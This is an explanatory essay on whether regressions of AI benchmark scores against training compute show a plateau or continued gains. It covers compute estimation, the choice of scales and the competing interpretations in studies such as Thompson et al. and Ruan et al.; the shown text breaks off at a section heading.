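# Regressions of AI performance on computing power: do they show a plateau or continued gains from scale?

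## What these regressions measure, and what "plateau" can mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers can estimate it for almost any large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, whoever built it. Several groups have therefore plotted the published test scores of many models against their training compute and fitted a curve through the points. The slope of the curve shows how much improvement in performance is associated with more compute. Researchers can extend the curve to higher compute to forecast the performance of larger models.

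Researchers disagree about whether these curves show performance levelling off or rising much as before, and some think the data are insufficient to distinguish the two. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice of axes and from the word "plateau", which people use for at least four different claims.

### Counting the operations

For a language model the usual estimate is

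C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, explains the six. Running the model forwards over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six.

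Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (D). The shortcut 6ND gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a table kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the same figure, as does Meta's own paper, so the shortcut works well when N and D are public.

Some models route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for these N should count only the active ones. The 2020 paper also left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the main 2022 follow-up (the "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues) counted every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this mismatch. When a developer publishes neither N nor D, analysts estimate compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database,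 gives the example of an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days. Multiplying that time by the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and assuming that training used 30% of that peak, gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For closed models the inputs can be little better than informed guesses, with margins of up to a factor of 31 in either direction.

Compute is almost always plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten (a "tenfold"), because the data cover such a wide range. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the best-scoring model of 2022–23 in its data with the best of 2024–25 and found that the later one used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues,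 2025) tested models ranging from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. On a linear axis one metre wide, the smallest of those models would be less than 0.02 mm from zero.

The logarithmic axis does change how the trend looks, though. An earlier study by the same lead authors, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), shows this. They had 24 language models write political messages and measured how far each message moved its readers' opinions. The effect grew by 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, or about 2.9 points per tenfold increase. The paper plots this fit twice. With parameters on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line, and with parameters on an ordinary axis it rises steeply and then bends until it is nearly flat. Both plots are correct, because going from 7 to 70 billion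 parameters adds 2.9 points with 63 billion extra parameters, while adding the next 2.9 points takes another 630 billion.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the impression left by the 2020 OpenAI charts "deceptive" because both axes are logarithmic, so a steady downward line can hide a steep rise in the resources required. He is right about the charts, but anyone who already thinks in tenfold increases, as people who plan training runs do, has taken this into account.

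### Strict and loose meta-regression

Descriptions of this work sometimes borrow the word "meta-regression" from medical statistics, where it means something fairly exact: a regression whose data points are results reported by separate studies, weighted by how precise each result is. *Maternal smoking and autism spectrum disorder*, an epidemiological paper, writes out the standard model. With a single predictor x it reads

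yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²) and eᵢ ~ N(0, vᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the effect found in study i, and eᵢ is that study's sampling error. The analyst takes the variance of eᵢ, vᵢ, from the study and treats it as known. The term uᵢ represents real differences between studies that the predictor doesn't explain, and the analyst estimates its variance, τ², from the data. Each study then gets the weight 1/(vᵢ + τ²), so more precise studies count for more. This weight is optimal for a random-effects model, according to *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates*.

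One meta-regression of this kind, *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), pooled 120 evaluations of language models from 41 studies, covering exams from ten countries or regions in nine languages. One study tested GPT-4 on 81 questions and another on 2,436. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be about 4.4 points in the small study and 0.8 in the large one, so it matters how the studies are weighted. GPT-4 scored 83% on the United States exam. GPT-3.5 scored about 24 points lower than GPT-4, and the later GPT-o1 about 12 points higher. Models scored roughly 8 points lower on the Chinese exam than on the American one.

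The predictors in that study were model version, exam system and exam language, but not model size or training compute. The data include three LLaMA models with 13, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the regression treats them as separate categories and ignores their sizes. The study therefore ranks models but doesn't estimate how scores change with compute. Even with all the predictors included, sampling error could explain only about an eighth of the remaining variation, so other factors also affect these scores considerably.

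The two persuasion studies do use scale as the predictor in a strict analysis. This is possible because they measure each model's effect on people, with a proper standard error. The 2025 study, with 76,977 participants, found that persuasion rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

Most of the work on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) is looser, and "cross-model regression" is a better name for it. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to 809 models:

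ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β_c log(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

The score yᵢ comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and cᵢ is training compute calculated by the 6ND rule. δₜ and νⱼ adjust for the release period and the developer. Unlike the medical equation, this one has no vᵢ or τ². Each model contributes one equally weighted point, and a single error term εᵢ combines luck on the test, errors in the compute figure and real differences between models. The paper interprets εᵢ as the individual model's efficiency, but that interpretation is only as reliable as the compute figures.

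The missing weighting probably matters less here than it would in a clinical trial with small samples, because benchmarks are large.

On a test with 10,000 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so weighting the scores by their precision would hardly change the fit. A bigger problem is that many of the 809 models are variants of a few base models, so a regression that treats them as independent will make its estimates look more precise than they are.

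### What goes on the vertical axis

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share answered wrongly. Both must lie between 0 and 100%, so neither can improve forever. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) point this out in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, and note that models already reach a perfect score on MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits.

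Converting a score to log-odds removes its bounds at 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. The hypothetical example below starts a model at 50% and adds 0.8 to its log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute.

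| Compute | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.0 | 50.0% | – | 50.0% | – |
| 10× | 0.8 | 69.0% | 19.0 | 31.0% | 38% |
| 100× | 1.6 | 83.2% | 14.2 | 16.8% | 46% |
| 1,000× | 2.4 | 91.7% | 8.5 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 10,000× | 3.2 | 96.1% | 4.4 | 3.9% | 53% |

Every column shows the same models. As computing power grows, accuracy flattens sharply and log-odds rise in a straight line, while each tenfold increase removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. Reporting only the fourth column therefore gives the opposite account of these results from reporting only the last.

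Pretraining loss, the fourth common scale, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. Loss has a floor above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

Some researchers prefer scales without a maximum. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) regresses the logarithm of a model's time horizon on the logarithm of its training compute. The time horizon is the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one estimated score per model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*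 (2026) argues that scores on a fixed benchmark can follow an S-curve against the logarithm of compute while an underlying capability scale rises in a straight line.

### The curves

A scaling law is a formula fitted to controlled training runs, in which one team varies size, data or compute and holds the rest of the recipe steady. The simplest one with a floor is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = E + kC^(−γ)

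In the formula L = E + kC^(−γ), L is the loss, C is compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove. The removable loss, kC^(−γ), shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. In a hypothetical case where γ is 0.05 and the removable loss is 0.50, ten times the compute reduces it to about 0.446, and another tenfold increase reduces it to about 0.397. Each reduction is about 11%, but the absolute drop gets smaller, so the formula itself implies diminishing returns.

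*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) found a rough power law in pooled data too, relating training compute to error rate across published computer-vision models.

The 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues split the compute into its two ingredients:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, the first term is the loss of an ideal model, which equals the entropy (the built-in unpredictability) of the text, and the second is the loss added by having only N parameters. The third is the loss added by having only D tokens to learn from. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore have different losses if one is large and trained briefly and the other is small and trained for longer.

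Loss can plateau when a developer enlarges its models but keeps the training text the same. Compute rises with N, the second term shrinks toward zero, and the loss approaches E + B/D^β. A plot of loss against compute would flatten, even though more data would lower the loss further. The Llama 3 family comes close to this case, since Meta trained its 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions on the same body of text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* corrects for this effect by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss.

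For benchmark scores, the usual choice is a logistic curve, an S-shape with a floor f and a ceiling g:

s(C) = f + (g − f) / (1 + e^(−m(log C − x₀)))

The floor is the expected score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. The curve is steepest at its midpoint x₀, and m sets how steep it is. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve of this family and interprets its ceiling as the performance that a training method would reach with very large compute. That compute is for a later stage of training than the one 6ND counts.

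When f is 0 and g is 100%, the logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, which is what Mertens and colleagues fit. Their equation fixes the ceiling at 100%, so they cannot use it to detect a lower one.

### Four claims called a plateau

The mildest plateau claim is that each tenfold increase in computing power now adds fewer points to the test score. In the table above, this happens from the second row on, even though gains in log-odds don't slow down. It must eventually happen on any bounded test, so by itself it is weak evidence about the models. It still matters to someone who needs a system to get a particular kind of question right, because they care about the points.

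A stronger claim is that new models fall below the curve fitted to old ones. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI scaling, thinks "diminishing returns" should mean this, and his note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines the term as doing worse than the known power laws predict. He argued this more fully in November 2024, in comments on *the importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner had quoted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model had missed its targets. Gwern replied, "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." He said developers had always used the shrinking returns to plan their models, so the report was news only if returns had shrunk more than predicted.

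He then asked where the shortfall was. The model might predict text worse than the scaling law predicted. It might predict text as well as expected but stagnate on benchmarks, or its benchmark scores might improve without impressing users. Or the developer might have scaled up by only ten times, rather than the hundred that separated earlier generations, which would make a modest gain unsurprising. These possibilities have different causes, and the rumours of the time did not distinguish them. His proposed test is good because it can reveal a shortfall. In the table, a score of 91.7% at 1,000× is exactly on the curve, however small the gain looks, but a score of 86% would be below it.

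People also say "plateau" when a fitted curve has a ceiling below 100%. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits MMLU-Pro scores with a curve that approaches about 95%, and estimates that another tenfold increase in compute would add one or two points. That small gain is a separate finding from the ceiling, which is a limit that no amount of compute would pass. A ceiling can also come from errors in the test's answer key.

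A straight line on a logarithmic axis has no ceiling, so anyone who infers one needs other grounds. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues expected an "imminent ceiling" on how persuasive models' messages could be, although adding curvature to their line did not improve the fit. They reasoned that larger models seemed to persuade better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and the best models already had full marks for both. This argument about mechanism is reasonable, but it did not come from the regression.

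The last and most literal claim is that more compute brings little or no gain. An estimate near zero does not establish this if its interval also includes a substantial gain. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the slope fell from 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute across all models to 0.32 among models that companies had refined with their own undisclosed methods. The interval for the lower estimate, −1.18 to 1.85, includes both zero and 1.59. Among models that the researchers had refined in one uniform way, the slope was 1.83 and clearly above zero. The companies' methods differed along with their compute, which may have obscured the relation.

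The regressions can be read in three ways. On the first reading, returns to compute are flattening, because each tenfold increase in compute raises scores by less and the fitted curves bend towards a ceiling. On the second, performance keeps rising with compute, because each tenfold increase still brings roughly the same gain on scales without a maximum. On the third, we cannot tell from the data which is right, because curves that level off and curves that keep rising fit the existing models about equally well and diverge only beyond their range.

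## The case that returns to compute are flattening

People who see flattening in these curves mostly argue that each new gain needs so much more compute than the last that developers will run short of money, chips or data before they get much further. Few of them claim that more compute has stopped helping.

### Thousands of times more compute to halve the error

An early version of the argument comes from image recognition and other tasks that predate chatbots. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected 1,058 research papers in five areas and related the models' error rates to the computing power they used. Thompson and colleagues expanded the study to 1,527 papers in 2022, covering image classification, object detection, face detection, image generation, pose estimation, question answering, machine translation, speech recognition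 and named-entity recognition (picking out the people, places and organisations in a text). They left out language models that write freely because they wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers.

Recovering the compute took a lot of manual work. The team searched a preprint repository for each task and test, read the papers, and noted the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time. Where a paper named a chip but not its speed, they looked the speed up. An Nvidia 1080 Ti, for example, performs about 10.6 trillion operations per second. The 2022 edition uses two measures:

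hardware burden = processors × operations per second × training time

network operations = epochs × passes per epoch × operations per pass

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Both measures add up all the stages of training. Hardware burden is the cruder measure because it counts the computation the chips could have done during training rather than the computation they did.

Most papers reported too little detail to calculate either measure of computing power. Of the 785 models in the 2022 edition, 114 had enough detail to calculate hardware burden and 91 had enough for network operations. The main regression, on the image-classification test ImageNet, therefore has 80 data points, although the search covered 1,527 papers.

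The equation is

log(1/error) = α + β log(compute)

where the error is the share of images that a model labels wrongly. The estimate of β is 0.082, with a standard error of 0.006. At that slope a tenfold increase in compute removes about 17% of the remaining errors, whatever the starting point. Halving the errors takes 2^(1/β) times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues round β to 0.08 and get more than 5,000 times (the unrounded slope gives about 4,700), with a 95% interval from 1,500 to 17,500. Compute alone accounts for 71% of the variation in their measure of performance.

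Thompson and colleagues compare this with a theoretical minimum. In statistical learning theory, prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. The networks they consider have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must also grow fourfold. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of data and parameters, so it rises sixteenfold. Real image classifiers needed thousands of times more, which Thompson's team took as a sign that much better methods might exist.

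The result held up in other versions of the regression. Using only the most efficient tenth of models gave nearly the same slope. Adding the calendar year as a second predictor, to stand in for better methods, lowered β to 0.065, and three years of better methods had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. This second regression favours the flattening view more than the first did, because it implies that compute alone would have to rise more than 40,000-fold to halve the error.

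Estimates for other tasks varied widely. Halving the error took roughly 1,400 times more compute in question answering and 65,000 times more in object detection. For named-entity recognition the estimate was over 100 billion times more, but it comes from 12 models and the authors call it preliminary. In machine translation, compute varied too little between models for them to estimate a slope.

None of these curves bends, and the gain shrinks only when measured in percentage points. From an error of 9%, the next tenfold increase in compute removes about 1.5 points. So this is the mildest of the plateau claims, plus the economic argument that nobody could pay for the increases required.

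### How the cost projections fared

Thompson and colleagues extended each curve to lower error rates and estimated what the compute would cost on the hardware available at the time. They did this in both editions, so the projections can be compared.

| Test and target error | Best error, 2020 edition | Projected cost, 2020 edition | Best error, 2022 edition | Projected cost, 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
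| ImageNet (image classification), 5% | 11.5% | $10¹¹ | 9.0% | $10⁹ |
| MS COCO (object detection), 30% | 46.7% | $10¹⁵ | 38.7% | $10⁶ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering), 2% | 4.6% | $10⁷ | 9.4% | $10¹² |
| CoNLL 2003 (named entities), 2% | 6.5% | $10³⁵ | 5.4% | $10²² |

The projected cost of reaching the object-detection target fell by a factor of a billion in two years. The projected cost for question answering rose, but the two editions start from such different error rates on that task that they probably scored the answers differently.

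In object detection, the slope in Thompson and colleagues' first edition implied that cutting the error from 46.7% to 38.7% would take about 10,000 times as much compute, or some 10²⁷ FLOP. The best models reached 38.7% by 2022, and the revised fit puts the compute for that at about 10²² FLOP, less than the first edition's estimate for 46.7%. Better methods had probably arrived in the meantime, and a line fitted to older models could not account for them.

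All the costs in the table assume a power law. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential form, in which each equal step in performance multiplies the compute by a constant factor. It fitted about as well, but in the 2022 edition it projected a cost of $10¹⁴ for the ImageNet target instead of $10⁹. They published both sets of projections, but a forecast that changes by a factor of 100,000 with the choice of formula is a weak guide to future costs.

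The economic part of the argument has held up less well than the statistical part. Thompson and colleagues thought their targets would require more compute than anyone would pay for. Their target of 5% error on ImageNet required about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have since used more than that to train general language models. The largest model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 persuasion study used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Thompson and colleagues underestimated how much companies would pay, but their observation that large cuts in error had taken thousandfold increases in compute does not depend on that forecast.

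### Pooled results or controlled experiments

People who followed scaling research objected sharply that the first edition fitted curves to scattered published results and ignored the controlled experiments behind scaling laws, which measure the trend much more precisely. The reference list supports this complaint, since it omits even the OpenAI scaling-law paper published earlier that year. The critics also doubted the advice to move towards more efficient methods, because they believed that the most efficient networks come from research on very large ones.

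In 2022 Thompson and colleagues responded to the controlled studies, arguing first that an experiment covers only the models its authors chose to build. The OpenAI paper, for instance, used a single training algorithm. Pooled results also include inventions that nobody in the experiment thought of.

Their second point was that a steep slope can mislead. If a model works well but would be useless with one less operation of training, it appears to gain enormously from a tiny amount of compute, but only because the version with less training fails. They thought something similar explained the slope for NASNet, a family of image classifiers in which halving the error seemed to take only about 40 times the compute. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest image models would have reached an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record,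 but no such model had appeared. EfficientNet, a family that stays close to the record at every size, scaled almost exactly like the field as a whole.

This is a good reason not to extrapolate from one family of models that looks impressive over a short range. But the pooled slope still doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the pooled models also differ in age and method, and the regression that includes the calendar year shows that these differences matter. Thompson and colleagues regard the mixture as a strength because they want to know how the whole field advances. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger training run needs to know the effect of compute with the methods held fixed.

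### A trillion dollars for 90%

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, made a similar case about programming, a commercially important skill. In its report *Scaling AI*, CSET projected how often programs written by a language model would pass their tests as the computing budget grew.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Share of failures removed per tenfold |
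|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | 35% | – |
| $100 million | about 75% | 25% | 29% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 20% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | 10% | 21% |

The first two columns are CSET's, and the others are calculated from them. The second column shows the sharply diminishing returns that the report describes, since the first $90 million buys ten points and the last $999 billion buys only another ten. But from $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase in spending removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, close to the 17% in the ImageNet regression. The figures are so rounded that the match may be luck, but it suggests that both studies describe a steady proportional improvement that becomes unaffordable rather than one that stops.

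CSET added that the record pass rates were already higher than any of these figures, including the trillion-dollar one, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. It concluded that ingenuity can outperform large investments. That is fair, but it also weakens the curve as a forecast, because the curve left out these improvements in how models are used, which raised pass rates more than it predicted several tenfold increases in training compute would.

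The report allows that shrinking gains may still justify rising costs, and that a small improvement might unlock a valuable or dangerous capability. But it also reported early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger models. Growth in the compute of the largest models seemed to be slowing, and people who could download any size of model for free preferred mid-sized ones. Still, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that training compute had continued to rise.

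### A curve with a ceiling near 95%

Both of those arguments allow performance to keep improving as long as someone pays for more compute. Hemant Shukla's December 2025 essay *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* makes a stronger claim. Its S-shaped curve for MMLU-Pro scores levels off near 95%. Shukla treats 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence, estimates that reaching it takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, and argues that scale alone will not get much further. He expects later progress to come from more efficient designs, better refinement after pretraining and more computation when a model answers.

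Very little of this curve comes from data. Shukla first fitted a polynomial to the models' scores, but dropped it because it stayed below 90% and gave him no scaling behaviour to extend. He then chose an S-curve, which has a ceiling by construction, and made it pass through two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. He took the exponent for how fast loss falls with compute, 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study. The shaded band around the curve, which looks like a margin of error, shows how the curve changes when he raises or lowers that exponent by about a quarter. He also tried other families of curve and found that they converged at high compute. The ones he names all level off too, so their agreement is weak evidence for a ceiling.

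Shukla borrows the wrong exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues. The 0.34 in their formula is α, which describes how loss falls with the number of parameters. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the removable loss falls with compute at the exponent αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15 with their β of 0.28. Loss therefore falls much more slowly with compute than Shukla assumes, and a curve built on 0.15 would probably approach its ceiling more gradually.

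The two anchor points are also unreliable. Shukla places Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 6ND rule gives roughly 6.5 × 10²⁴ for 70 billion parameters and the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for the family. He places Claude 4.1 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but Anthropic does not publish the compute of its models. If his guess for Claude were right, the corrected anchors would be about 0.2 orders of magnitude apart instead of one, and two points that close together provide almost no information about the slope between them.

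The essay reports a statistical error for only one quantity, the exponent for how fast the gains shrink, which it gives as 0.554 ± 0.004. Shukla got this exponent by fitting a power law to the upper end of his own smooth curve. The small error shows that one formula closely matches the other, but it does not measure how well either matches the models' performance.

His figures for the remaining gains aren't quite consistent either. His headline figure is one or two points per tenfold increase in compute, but elsewhere he gives a rate of about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. If the rate is 12 points where the curve is at 90%, and it falls by his factor of 3.6 with each tenfold increase, the remaining gains total about 9 points, which would put the ceiling near 99%. The essay is useful for stating clearly what a ceiling would mean for investors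 and developers, but it doesn't measure one.

### A shrinking lead for the largest spender

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and the same Neil Thompson, reaches a related conclusion by another method. It uses a scaling law to estimate how much of a lead money can buy. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes the set-up. Two developers each begin with $1,000 of training compute. One raises its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, keeps its budget at $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. The researchers track the difference between the two models' losses.

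The logic is easy to reproduce in simplified form. Let hardware and methods multiply everyone's effective compute by a each year, and let the large spender's budget grow by a further factor b. If the removable loss is R at the start and falls as compute to the power −γ, the gap after t years is

gap = R × (a^(−γt) − (ab)^(−γt))

The gap is zero at the start, when the budgets are equal, and grows as the large spender pulls ahead. But both terms shrink towards zero as t increases, because neither model can get below the irreducible loss, so the gap must eventually close.

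According to the brief, better methods double effective compute about every eight months and hardware doubles it about every two years, which together make a equal to 4. The following hypothetical case uses a = 4, b = 3.6, γ = 0.15 and a starting removable loss of 1.

| Years | Growing budget ÷ fixed budget | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, growing budget | Gap | Ratio of the losses |
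|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.660 | 0.449 | 0.211 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 168 | 0.435 | 0.202 | 0.233 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 28,000 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.149 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 800 million | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 22 |

The gap peaks after three or four years and then closes, which is the paper's result. It closes even though by the last row one developer is spending $800 billion and the other is still spending $1,000. In the last column, however, the leader's advantage grows throughout, and by the end its removable loss is 1/22 of its rival's.

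Which column matters depends on how valuable the last small reductions in loss are. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson favour the difference because, as the gap closes, an observer needs more and more text to tell the two models apart, so ordinary users would find it hard to notice which one they were using. That seems right for everyday conversation, but it's less convincing where small differences add up. The authors themselves name competitive games as a setting where a rival with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead.

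They also caution that a new way of training could change the law, as could training on synthetic or specially selected data, if models learned skills that no human text contains. They find a plateau on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, but warn that convergence there might reflect the limits of the test. They also see rapid convergence among commercial models with fixed budgets for answering questions, though they call these data suggestive but sparse.

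The meek developer improves only because better methods and hardware reach it as fast as they reach everyone else, and I think the argument depends heavily on this assumption. If the leaders kept their methods to themselves, the gap would take longer to close.

Some small models perform nearly as well as much larger ones. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. The two models also differ in methods and data, so the example is better evidence that small developers can catch up than it is for any particular slope of performance against compute.

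### Medical exams and the largest models

*Generalist large language models in a specialized world* (Buonocore, Russo and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer direct evidence that increasing model size stops helping. The researchers gave 37 language models nearly 11,000 five-choice questions from three Italian exams: the admission test for medical school, the licensing exam for doctors and the admission test for hospital residency. The questions had not been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers sorted the models into six classes by the number of parameters active when they answer.

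| Active parameters | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| 1–5 billion | 30.3% | 57.2% |
| 5–10 billion | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| 10–50 billion | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| 50–100 billion | 86.8% | 90.9% |
| Over 100 billion | 85.9% | 91.3% |

Accuracy climbs steeply and then stalls in the last row because of one exam. Above 100 billion parameters, mean accuracy rose by 5 points on the medical-school test and by 2.6 on the licensing exam, but fell by 10 on the residency test. The residency test has only 966 of the questions, yet the overall mean counts all three exams equally. If every question counts the same, the largest class scores about 88% and the class below it about 86%, so accuracy rises slightly instead of falling.

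The boundary between the top two classes is also uncertain. Several companies do not disclose the size of their models, so the researchers used approximate figures. They list Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having more than 100 billion parameters, but in their results they put it in the class below, where it has the best score. Each of these classes has only a handful of models, so moving one could change the comparison. The researchers also ran each model only once and compressed some of the larger ones to fit the available hardware.

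Parameter count is also not the same as training compute, and a best score of 91% leaves little room for improvement on these exams. Buonocore and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that size mattered more than anything else they examined. They also concluded that specialised medical or Italian models had no advantage over large general ones.

### Running short of data and money

The most prominent recent statement about limits to scaling comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, which publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main findings. According to the first, scaling produced the chief advances in generative AI over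 the past five years, but the approach "is running into data and compute constraints". The panel sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and towards compute used when a model answers.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that scaling is nearing its limits because new high-quality data is running short and the compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The study's twelve-person panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, thinks further progress will come from better algorithms, more modestly sized models and letting models reason for longer.

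These are limits on developers' inputs, which are different from falling returns. A company could be unable to afford the next tenfold increase in compute even if it would bring as large a gain as the last one. The shortage of data bears more directly on returns, because loss flattens when developers enlarge their models without adding text. So if the panel is right about data, curves that have been straight so far could start to flatten.

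The panel does not expect progress to slow as a result. The last of its findings in Smith's list is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the past five did.

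## The case that performance keeps rising with compute

Researchers who expect continued gains argue that the best models have improved mainly because developers trained them with far more compute, and that ability can keep rising after test scores reach their maximum. Few of these researchers think gains are cheap, and some expect progress to slow if developers can no longer afford the next tenfold increase in compute.

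### A layer between compute and scores

The cross-model method took its present form in 2024. Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) fitted S-curves of benchmark scores against compute across publicly available models from different developers, according to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Before that, most researchers fitted such curves within one family of models, which usually has only three to five sizes.

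Pooling gives many more data points but mixes training recipes of very different quality. Owen corrected for one of these differences, which is that developers often train small models on more text than the scaling laws recommend because small models are cheaper to run. His correction, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) also use, adjusts each model's compute in the same way as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does. It doesn't account for differences in the quality of the data and training methods.

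Ruan and colleagues handled those by adding a step between compute and scores. They collected 77 base models, which have been pretrained but not refined further, from 21 families. They compared the models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that capture the most variation. One average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three together captured about 97%. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so three numbers describe it almost as fully as all eight scores.

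They call these numbers capabilities, and use them in two equations:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

ln(E / (1 − E)) = βS + α

Here S is a model's capability, C its training compute and E its error rate on some target task. θ_f and ν_f vary by model family f, while α and β are the same for every model. A family with better data therefore gets more capability from the same compute, but two models with equal capability should get the same score on the task, even if they come from different families. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that, within each family, the log-odds of an error fall linearly with log compute.

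The first equation matters most for the case that gains continue. Within each family, the main capability rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because a straight line fits three to five points closely unless the bend between them is sharp. Ruan and colleagues also say that families have too few model sizes for reliable predictions.

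The capability measure is also limited because it is a weighted average of ordinary benchmark scores. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, it must flatten when models approach full marks on all eight tests. The second equation, like the regression by Mertens and colleagues, fixes the ceiling at 100%, so it cannot show a plateau below that level.

The intermediate step also let Ruan and colleagues estimate how much compute the recipe for Llama 2, an older Meta family, would have needed to match a given model, and so place every model on a single axis. The calculation needs only benchmark scores, so they could include GPT-4 even though OpenAI has not published its training compute.

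### Percentage points per tenfold

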